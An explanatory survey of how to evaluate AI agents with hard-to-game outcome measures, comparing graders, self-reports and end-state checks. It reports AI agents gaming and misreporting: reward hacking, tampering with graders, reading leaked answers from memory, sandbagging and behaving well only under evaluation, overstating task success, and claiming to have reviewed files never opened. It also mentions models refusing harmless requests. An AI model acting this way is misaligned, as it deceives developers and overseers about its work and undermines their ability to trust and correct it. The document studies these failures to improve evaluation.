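# Hard-to-game outcome measures for evaluating AI system behaviour

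## What makes an outcome measure hard to game

An *outcome measure* is a score computed from what an AI system's actions produced, such as software tests passed, money earned, forecasts that came true or database records changed. What anyone says about those actions does not count towards the score. A *self-report* is the system's own statement of what it did, would do or is like. A *stated description* is what somebody else says about the system's behaviour, such as a user's impression or a system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Outcome measures suit agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps, especially well because agents leave behind files and accounts that an evaluator can inspect.

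A customer tells a shop's AI customer service agent that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her 84 dollars back. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email, and the shop's policy allows refunds on damaged goods. The agent's closing message, "I have refunded your order", is a self-report. The system card's description of the model as reliable at following company policy and the customer's five-star rating of the conversation are both stated descriptions. To measure the outcome, a program checks that the shop's database in its *end state*, as the agent left it, shows one refund of 84 dollars on the right order and no other altered records.

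The agent's message, the five-star rating and the database check can disagree. If the payment tool returned an error and the agent overlooked it, the message is an *overclaim* (a report of more success than the record shows), the rating is based on that message, and only the database check gives the correct result. But if a human colleague had already issued the refund, the database check would pass an agent that did nothing.

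A score can be very easy to earn even when it doesn't depend on anyone's account of what happened, as in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Some of its customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct end state for those tasks is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a trivial agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

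Some things can only be measured by self-report. In medicine, the word "outcome" covers patients' own reports as well as their performance on set tasks. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary for American drug regulation, notes that a symptom known only to the patient can be measured only by the patient's report. Outcome measures that don't rely on self-report are suited to things that leave observable evidence.

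### Integrated, objective and hard to game

People who praise a metric tend to run several virtues together. An *integrated* measure is one quantity that sums the effects of many separate actions, such as a final bank balance. An *objective* measure is one on which independent scorers following the stated rule would agree. A measure is *hard to game* if raising it is costly unless one also raises the thing it stands for. Each property can occur without the others:

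| Measure | Integrated | Objective | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent sent a confirmation email | no | yes | no |
| A manager's overall impression of a year's work | yes | no | no |
| A specialist's mark for one long oral examination | no | no | yes |
| The prime factors of one very large number | no | yes | yes |
| The bank balance of a firm whose manager can edit the ledger | yes | yes | no |

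A measure that sums over many actions is somewhat harder to game, because one lucky step changes the total very little. But the total doesn't show how it was reached. In Vending-Bench, for example, the score is the bank balance, and a fraudulent sale adds to it just as an honest one does.

The factoring example seems the hardest to game, provided the agent can't access the answer, because anyone can check the answer by multiplication and no efficient method of finding it is known. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, and Zhu and colleagues report that agents could obtain the right result by reading memory outside their own area. How hard a measure is to game therefore depends on the setting and the agent's ability, and a measure can become easier to game even if its scoring rule stays the same.

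### From action to claim

A claim such as "this model handles refunds well" depends on four steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way: the agent's action changes something in the world, a record captures the change, a *grader* (a program, a person or another model) turns the record into a score, and someone draws the claim from the score.

**Action to change.** An agent can produce the right change in the wrong way. It might issue the correct refund after skipping the identity check or reading another customer's file. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that 27% to 78% of reported successes were cases of "corrupt success", in which the agent reached the correct end state but broke procedure. Something other than the agent's action can also cause the change, as with the helpful colleague above.

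A record may not match the change it is supposed to capture. A database field can read "refunded" even though the bank rejected the transfer, or the agent might write to the field directly without moving any money. More often the record is accurate but incomplete. A refund table, for example, doesn't show whether the agent sent a rude email or made a false promise along the way.

When a grader turns the record of an outcome into a score, it can produce a *false pass*, scoring a bad result as good, or a *false fail*, scoring a good result as bad. For graders that compare end states, Zhu and colleagues ask that the answer key include every state a successful agent could reach, that the comparison cover records the agent should have left unchanged, and that the target be too complex for a trivial edit to match. Omitting acceptable states causes false fails, and ignoring the records that should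 be unchanged causes false passes. Some agents also tamper with the grader itself.

A correct score can still fail to support the claim based on it, as happened with τ-bench. An untouched database was the right end state for a forbidden request, and the grader read it correctly. The mistake was to take a pass as evidence that the agent knew the airline's rules. Zhu and colleagues call the missing property task validity, which means that an agent should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this requirement to the whole test procedure and quantifies the problem as the score an agent gets through a shortcut minus the score it gets by the intended route.

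This last link is weakest for claims about future conduct. A model may recognise that it is in a test (*evaluation awareness*), and it may underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*). A better grader does not help much if the model behaves well only when it is being graded. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the general difficulty to Lance Armstrong's career, in which he looked unusually clean through years of drug testing because he was unusually good at hiding his doping.

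### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the property one cares about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this breakdown.

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects high values of the proxy also selects for noise.
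- *Extremal*: the relation held in the range where people observed it and fails far outside. A shop may find that quick replies go with satisfied customers, but a reply after two seconds that reads only "noted" lies in a different regime.
- *Causal*: someone intervenes on the proxy and the goal does not follow. Customers who receive confirmation emails are mostly customers who got refunds; sending the email to everybody refunds nobody.
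- *Adversarial*: another party with different goals acts on the proxy, knowing that it counts. An agent that writes "refunded" into the table because the grader reads that table is an example, and so is *reward hacking* in general, which means raising the score without doing the intended task.

Only the adversarial case is gaming in the ordinary sense. The regressional case needs no bad faith from anybody, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid it. Its size is easy to work out. Let a system's score *S* be its true value *V* plus an error *E*, where *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero and variance 1. One system scores 3. The expected true value is then

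*S* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

Half of the impressive score is probably luck. A more precise measure helps a good deal: with an error variance of a quarter, the same score would imply a true value of 2.4. Selecting from more systems makes the overstatement worse. On the original assumptions, the best of ten systems scores about 2.2 on average and has a true value of about 1.1, while the best of a thousand scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3. The larger group yields a better system, but its score overstates its true value by roughly twice as much. Anyone who tries a thousand variants of a model and publishes the best result should expect a shortfall of this kind even from systems that aren't gaming the measure.

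### Surrogate and hard endpoints

Patients have died because of proxy failures in medicine, and the field has developed a vocabulary for these failures. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines a *surrogate endpoint* as one that substitutes in a trial for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Doctors call events such as death, which leave little room for interpretation, *hard endpoints*.

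The standard case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that arise in the ventricles, and those who do have a higher risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so doctors were prescribing them to hundreds of thousands of patients a year. The trial tested whether suppression saved lives. Its investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and then randomised only the 1,727 whose arrhythmia the drugs had suppressed, so success on the surrogate measure was required for entry.

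The *Preliminary report* (1989) found that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the treatment was meant to prevent, occurred in 4.5% of patients on the drugs and 1.2% of those on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

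DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, set two requirements for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the outcome that matters, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must capture its whole net effect on that outcome. The second requirement fails whenever the treatment also affects the outcome by some other path. In their cancer example, patients whose tumours shrink do live longer, yet across 24 trials of one drug class the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour response and its effect on survival was only 0.57. This applies fairly directly to AI. Even if a score ranks today's models correctly, training a model to raise the score may not improve what it stands for.

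Hard endpoints can still be gamed by selecting which cases are counted. A hospital can lower its death rate by turning away the sickest patients, even if it records every death accurately. In the arrhythmia trial, random assignment prevented this kind of selection, so the design mattered as much as the endpoint.

### What the measure leaves out

Even an accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, prove this for a contractor who renovates a home. He gives an amount of attention *t*₁ to things nobody can measure, such as courtesy and care over detail, and *t*₂ to something measurable, such as finishing on time. His pay is α*x* + β, where *x* is a noisy signal of *t*₂ alone. How burdensome he finds the work depends only on the total *t*₁ + *t*₂, and up to some total he is happy to work without extra pay.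 A job done with no care (*t*₁ = 0) is worth nothing to the homeowner, even if it finishes on time.

If α is above zero, an hour on punctuality earns the contractor money and an hour on care earns him none. He finds both equally taxing, so he spends all his time on punctuality and the job becomes worthless. If α is zero, he has no reason to prefer either and will split his time as the homeowner asks. The best linear contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk. In general, rewarding a measured task draws effort away from unmeasured ones that compete for the same attention. The model also allows for signals that unwanted activity can change; Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the manipulation of accounting figures.

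For an AI system, training or selection on a score takes the place of pay. The distortion still occurs, because if the refund grader never reads the emails, the score doesn't reward good ones. The remedy does not transfer well, since it relies on a worker who will do a decent job for a flat wage, and there is no obvious equivalent for a model in training.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) lists several ways to make a metric harder to game. A designer can try to game the metric before releasing it, combine several metrics that trade off against one another, keep the metric secret, choose it only after the fact, randomise the weights, add human judgement, or use the metric as a threshold instead of a quantity to maximise. For the refund agent, this might mean checking the database on every case and reading a few randomly chosen conversations in full. Most of these methods have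 drawbacks. For example, secrecy also makes a metric difficult for outsiders to trust, and choosing a metric afterwards leaves room for favouritism.

### How evaluators check a measure

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after. The idea goes back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who in 1955 considered tests of attributes that nobody can observe directly. Researchers who evaluate AI have been slow to adopt it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which a little under half of the benchmarks had no reported construct validation.

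A measure should agree with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different properties (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this for 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that developers report with a new commercial model. The study covered only single-turn tasks, so its findings may not apply to agent benchmarks.

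Agreement among benchmarks is weak evidence if they all share a flaw. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the measure with something independent that bears on the same property, such as an expert's inspection of the work or results in later use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this criterion validity and singles out its predictive form, which is whether a score predicts performance in deployment.

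Checking a grader means counting its false passes and false fails against careful human verdicts. *Grading the Grader* (2026) measures these errors with precision, the share of the grader's passes that are correct, and recall, the share of correct results that the grader passes. A single agreement rate can hide which kind of error is more common. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which scores agents by the effects of their tool calls, human annotators reviewed 750 results and agreed with the automatic grader on 74% of them, but they agreed with about 95% of its passes. False passes therefore make up at most about 5 of the 26 percentage points of disagreement, and false fails make up the rest. The grader understates what agents can do, but its passes are fairly trustworthy.

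How much a grader's error rate matters depends on how often agents succeed. A grader might pass 95% of good results and 5% of bad ones. If 800 of 1,000 results are good, it issues 770 passes, of which 10 are false. If only 100 are good, it issues 140 passes, of which 45 are false, nearly a third. Hard tasks, where most attempts fail, therefore need a much stricter grader than easy ones. The 5% rate will probably also rise when developers train or select agents on the score, since any method of producing false passes earns the same reward as good work.

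## What models say about their own behaviour, tested against what they do

Asking a model how it would behave takes far less work than building and running a test, and a question can cover situations that nobody could safely stage. Accurate answers could replace many outcome measures, but a statement about future conduct gives evaluators no behaviour to inspect. An agent's claim that it would never issue a forbidden refund is weak evidence until somebody measures what it does when customers push for one.

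*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine models from six companies and compared their behaviour with their own predictions of it. The nine behavioural tests cover areas including demographic bias, lying under pressure, reward hacking and breaches of company policy.

### From a measured rate to a correlation

One test measures sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to give way to a user who is wrong. The model answers questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When it answers correctly, the user insists that another option is right. Each subject is one *condition*, and its measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. Separately, the model reads a description of the situation and predicts how many times out of 100 it would give way.

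The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is +1 if the predictions follow the measured rates perfectly and around 0 if they carry no information about which subjects are worse. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0, as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did on the sycophancy test by predicting 0% throughout.

Measured rates are noisy too. A model that would give way on 30% of all possible questions in a subject will often give way on 20% or 40% of a sample of twenty. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate a *noise ceiling*, the correlation a perfect predictor would reach. They simulate pairs of repeat measurements from the observed rates, correlate the two halves of each pair to get a reliability, and take its square root as the ceiling. If the reliability is below 0.5 (a ceiling of about 0.71), they drop that model's result on that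 test. Without this step, a low correlation might only mean that there was no stable behaviour to predict.

They also had to avoid picking whichever question wording happened to work. For eight of the nine tests, they chose the wording using some of the conditions, such as 34 of the 57 exam subjects, and then scored the remaining conditions once. They wrote down their main claims before looking at these remaining conditions, called the frozen test split.

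Even a high correlation on the test split wouldn't show self-knowledge, because a model may predict its own behaviour from what it has read about AI assistants in general. The controls address this by leaving out the model's answers about itself. One uses answers about "capable AI agents in general", another uses other models' answers about themselves, and a third uses only the average of the rates measured for the other models.

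| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's answer after seeing its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model's answer after seeing those rates | +0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
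| The same question about AI agents in general, with the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact items | +0.35 |
| The model's behaviour on newly generated scenarios | +0.14 |
| Other models' measured behaviour on the same test | +0.53 |

### Answers about AI in general

Asking models directly about their own behaviour is close to useless for predicting it. Showing them the exact test items helps, but the correlation is still only +0.24, about a quarter of the maximum the noise would allow. Asking how AI agents in general would behave on the same items predicts a model's behaviour just as well. The clearest check for self-knowledge is to compare each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

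Model size made little difference to self-report scores. Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.02 higher than six smaller models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the study can't rule out a modest improvement with scale.

A null result of this kind means little if models all behave alike, because then there is nothing particular to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation belongs to the individual model as

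1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling. On the reward hacking test *r* averages 0.89. With a ceiling of, say, 0.94, the share is about 0.10, which matches their estimate. On the exam itself, where models find the same subjects hard, it is about 0.04.

Breaches of airline policy in τ²-bench are at the other end, with a share of about 0.97. In this successor to τ-bench, customers keep pressing for what the rules forbid. Other models' behaviour did not help predict a model's breaches (−0.09), so self-knowledge would have been most valuable on this test. Yet models shown the opening of each task predicted their own breaches at only +0.11. However, each model had only seven test conditions, and it is hard to predict a long conversation from its opening. The strongest evidence against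 self-knowledge comes from the single-turn tests, where the model sees everything that defines the condition.

### Flattery, and training a model on its own record

Models consistently rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact test items. On the exam, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it carries less weight than the claims they fixed in advance.

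Self-reports were on average 19 points below measured behaviour. The gap reached 42 points on PropensityBench, where an agent under pressure can use a forbidden tool that works as well as the permitted one. Asking the generic question removes much of this bias but probably not all of it, since the answers were still 9 points too low on the development data.

Models that misreport their own behaviour may be hiding it or may not know how they behave. Survey researchers use list experiments to ask about embarrassing subjects. Respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them, and researchers compare answers to lists with and without the sensitive item to estimate how common it is, so nobody has to admit to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four tests and found zero correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour. This suggests that the models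 don't know how they behave, but the study can't fully rule out strategic misreporting, such as a model denying an ability it has.

Finetuning four models on records of their own measured behaviour improved their predictions, but only for the kind of question in the training data. Training on rates helped the models predict rates from a description but did not help them make predictions from exact items, and training on single prompts did not help them predict general tendencies. The finetuning also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before it. An accurate self-description would have to remain true after the model was trained on it, which one round of training doesn't guarantee. Training a model to confess to what it has just done avoids this problem because the behaviour has already happened when the model answers.

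Research on introspection has reached more hopeful conclusions about a narrower question. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own individual responses and took the results as evidence of privileged access. Lindsey at Anthropic reported a form of introspection on a model's internal activations that grows with capability. Blandfort and Pawar cite both results, which in their interpretation need not conflict with their own. A property of one response exists in the computation that produces the response, so training might connect a report to it, but a rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in any single computation. Nobody has tested this interpretation directly.

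### Behaviour on new scenarios predicted badly too

One result weakens the case for replacing self-report with behavioural tests. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write 25 new scenarios from the description of each condition, ran the model under test twice on each scenario, and had another model grade its behaviour. This method used the most resources of any they tried, and its correlation with behaviour on the original test was +0.14. Making the model choose which of two situations was riskier took few resources and reached +0.22.

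The study only partly supports the conclusion that a behavioural test must resemble the setting it stands for. When the scenario writer also saw ten of the real test items and could reuse them, the correlation was +0.11, no better than before. On one test, which puts agents in situations that invite blackmail or leaking, the new scenarios did well (+0.56) even without those items. So the added resemblance was either the wrong kind or too slight, and the results don't show which.

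Other models' behaviour on the original items was easily the best predictor, at +0.53. It predicted a model's behaviour on those items much better than the same model's behaviour on rewritten items did. Small features of a test item apparently have a large effect on what models do. The weak point of an outcome measure is therefore drawing a broader claim from the score, because a carefully graded result on one set of tasks may not hold for another set that fits the same description.

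The correlations only measure how well a method ranks fairly similar conditions, such as one exam subject against another. A method that ranks these badly can still show whether a model hacks rewards often or rarely. The new scenarios were not very good at this either. They understated the measured rates by 11 points on average, compared with an error of 19 points for self-report.

### Personality questionnaires

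Most studies of self-report give the model a questionnaire written for people and treat the result as its personality, rather than asking how often it does something. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores predict behaviour. They gave twelve instruction-tuned models one questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation, then measured risk-taking, social bias, sycophancy and two forms of honesty. In the risk task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing them for bad ones.

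About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only one model, Qwen3 235B, was clearly above chance, at 82%. Agreement with people is a debatable standard, because a model's score could predict its behaviour differently from how a person's would. But a score is of little use to an evaluator who doesn't know in advance which behaviour a high score predicts.

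Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, with regression coefficients between 3.6 and 4.4 across three prompt styles. Sycophancy, which is associated with agreeableness in people, changed little, with coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32. Instruction tuning also affected self-reports more than behaviour. It made questionnaire answers steadier, which looks like evidence of a real trait.

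A defender of questionnaires could object that a general statement about personality has little to do with a card game. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) linked statements to behaviour much more closely. The researchers took statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, reworded 155 of them as advice a chatbot might give, and built scenarios from each in which one action supports the statement and the other opposes it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.

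Three people had to agree that each scenario tested its statement. They rejected 8% of the scenarios. When the researchers secretly swapped the statements in a sample of 100, the same people rejected 87%, so they were evidently paying attention. Ten other people chose the better action in each of the 2,262 remaining scenarios. Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times in free text, under instructions to recommend one option. All ten people would have turned down the Iceland deal, but Grok 4, a model from xAI, recommended booking it.

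To compare self-reports with behaviour, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios where human agreement was below 70%, since a model might sensibly depart from its general tendency when one option is plainly better. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is limited evidence of a mismatch, because the share of impulsive choices depends on how tempting the scenarios are. The ranking of the models is better evidence. Those that described themselves as more impulsive, or more empathetic, were often not the ones that acted that way. The researchers show this in plots without giving a correlation, so the size of the mismatch is hard to compare with the other studies.

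### A questionnaire for language models, and a problem with model judges

Human traits may be the wrong terms for describing language models, which differ in ways that people don't vary much, such as how often they add disclaimers nobody asked for. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviour that earlier research had documented in models, such as refusing harmless requests, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers to 240 of the items yielded five scales with excellent internal consistency (0.93 or above): responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The items were grouped into these scales using only the models' answers, not their observed behaviour.

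Contreras measured behaviour by collecting 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies, on the same five qualities. None of the three models rated models from its own developer.

Across the 25 models, self-report correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People and model judges agreed at 0.51, so there were real differences between the models for self-report to predict. People rated guardedness most reliably, but self-report correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it about two standard deviations above average. Self-report matched human ratings most closely on verbosity, at 0.40, but self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model produced.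 With only 25 models, the figures for individual qualities are uncertain; Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

Self-reported responsiveness, which is roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, correlated with model judges' ratings at 0.53 and with people's at 0.18. Someone who validated the questionnaire against model judges alone would have concluded that it worked. The difference between the correlations could be chance, since its *p*-value of 0.04 comes from a single uncorrected test, but it survived adjustments for length and formatting. The common safeguard of checking that three model judges agree would not have caught the problem, since all three may share the same idea of a good assistant.

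Model judges also seemed to confuse verbosity with length. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people, who apparently responded to padding as well as length. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave their model judge the easier task of identifying which of two written actions a reply recommended, and it matched their own verdict on all 100 replies they checked. A model judge is therefore much more useful for deciding what a reply recommends than for deciding how responsive it is. Its verdicts on abstract qualities need to be checked against people's before they are used as a standard for anything else.

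### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Even in people, broad personality traits predict specific acts weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Stated intentions about a particular act predict it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, asked in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* whether the earlier failure came from the instrument and the setting.

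The experiment tested eleven models on four tasks and crossed three choices, each with two options. The questionnaire measured either the Big Five personality traits or, following psychology's Theory of Planned Behaviour, intentions and attitudes towards the task (for example, whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a card game). The questionnaire and the task came either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The variation within each model came either from settings such as temperature and system prompt or from assigned characters.

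Specific questions in the same conversation worked. Averaged over risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the correlation was +0.40, within the human range, while the best Big Five trait on any of these tasks reached +0.07. Moving the task to a fresh conversation gave a more mixed picture:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (whether confidence matches accuracy and stays consistent) | +0.67 | +0.53 |
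| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The collapse for sycophancy occurred because the self-report was influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. With the questionnaire still in view, models tended to act in line with the answers they had just given. Their questionnaire answers were similar in both arrangements (a correlation of +0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02).

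The results for honesty were much stronger, and they are the best evidence in these studies that a model's statement can predict its later conduct, but they depend on a few models. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between separate conversations, while Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14. Assigning characters to the models made their self-reports steadier, but all nine models that had failed still failed.

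Implicit bias is harder to interpret. Models that declared a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes consistently produced more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. A stable negative correlation is informative, but a user who took the declaration at face value would be misled. Including this task lowers the same-conversation average to +0.25.

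Another difference is that these correlations track how one model's behaviour shifts as its settings or character change, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations and Contreras compared models. A questionnaire could track the effect of a new system prompt quite well and still be no help in choosing between two products.

The favourable conditions are uncommon in practice. A developer usually questions a model in one session and releases it into millions of others, so Kocielnik and colleagues treat separate conversations as the relevant test for deployment and recommend that safety evaluations use them. The closest everyday case to the same-conversation arrangement is an agent that writes a plan and then carries it out with the plan still in its context. The plan may well be a fair guide to what the agent does next, but partly because writing it steers the agent. A match between plan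 and action is therefore poor evidence about sessions in which nobody asked for a plan.

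## Agents' reports of finished work, checked against the result

An agent should be able to report on a job it has just finished more accurately than it can predict its future behaviour, because most of the tool calls are still in its context. People also act on these reports. A developer who hands a task to a coding agent may read little besides its closing message.

### How an end-state check works

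Benchmarks in the τ-bench family score each conversation by comparing the final database with the state a correct agent would have left.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven websites that the researchers host themselves. To pass a task, an agent must meet all of its obligations (changes the agent must make) and preserve all of its invariants (data the agent must leave alone). One task is to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks only four gets partial credit but fails, and an agent that marks all five plus an unrelated message also fails. Any sequence of clicks that leads to the right state passes.

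The researchers ran every task twice, once on the normal site and once with a fault that a competent user could notice and work around, such as a slow server, a decoy record or a false success message. In one pair of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop, and it succeeded on the normal site. On the faulty site, it submitted the return, received a false success code and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. The run failed because the server had not recorded the return. A grader that relied on the agent's declaration would have passed both runs.

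Website faults lowered the pass rates of six browser agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. People's pass rate fell by 10.0 points at their first attempt on a subset of 140 tasks. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the faulty-site runs it declared finished had failed. Four of the six agents declared almost every run finished, so a user could learn very little from their declarations about which tasks had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of runs finished, but more than half of those had also failed. Yin and colleagues designed the faults to cause trouble, so agents are probably wrong less often on sites that work.

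### False reports in everyday coding work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what coding agents tell developers in ordinary use. It draws on SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations in which another research group had already marked 1,221 passages as inaccurate self-reports. Yang and colleagues kept the cases where a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

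This left 395 claims. They traced each one to the first report that contained it and compared the claim with the recorded commands, outputs and files. A later test counted as evidence only if it concerned the same version of the code under the same conditions. They could not settle 56 of the claims from the records. Two researchers independently sorted the other 339 into types. Their agreement averaged 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

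| Type of false report | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | "Done", when the work had gone to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | One component blamed for silent audio, with no test to isolate it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A fix said to be in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

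The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two types.

In the "Done" case, a developer wanted changes added to an existing pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result to the main copy of the project, but the pull request was linked to a contributor's own copy. The developer noticed the mistake only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's report was easy to believe because the merge, the tests and the upload had all happened.

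Overstatements of success took three main forms. In 110 claims, the agent called something complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour that failed under a condition included in the task. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested only 100. In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. One agent tested a plugin against a mock client and said the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

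The 69.3% is a share of only the errors that users caught and agents admitted. Users probably notice a feature that doesn't work more readily than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims. To measure how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 reports against the records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57. These counts include minor errors, such as a miscounted list, as well as false claims of deployment, so fewer than 37% of reports would mislead a developer about whether the job was finished. The sample comes from people who had agreed to log their sessions in public repositories, and commercial work may differ.

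### Claims to have read files that stayed closed

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which is based on whether an agent opened a file, a fact that isn't debatable in the way that the completeness of a piece of software can be. The benchmark has five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service with 100 files or a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each job asks for a short written assessment that includes how the agent scoped its review. All the files fitted within the context window of each commercial model, and nothing in the prompts encouraged cheating.

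A program counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. This rule is lenient, since an agent gets credit for a whole file after seeing one line. If a run left any file untouched, a model judge (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's written work with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, had not mentioned it, or had explicitly claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading in the last two cases.

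| Model | Runs that touched every file | Explicit false claim, among incomplete runs | Misleading, among incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 85% |
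| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 95% |
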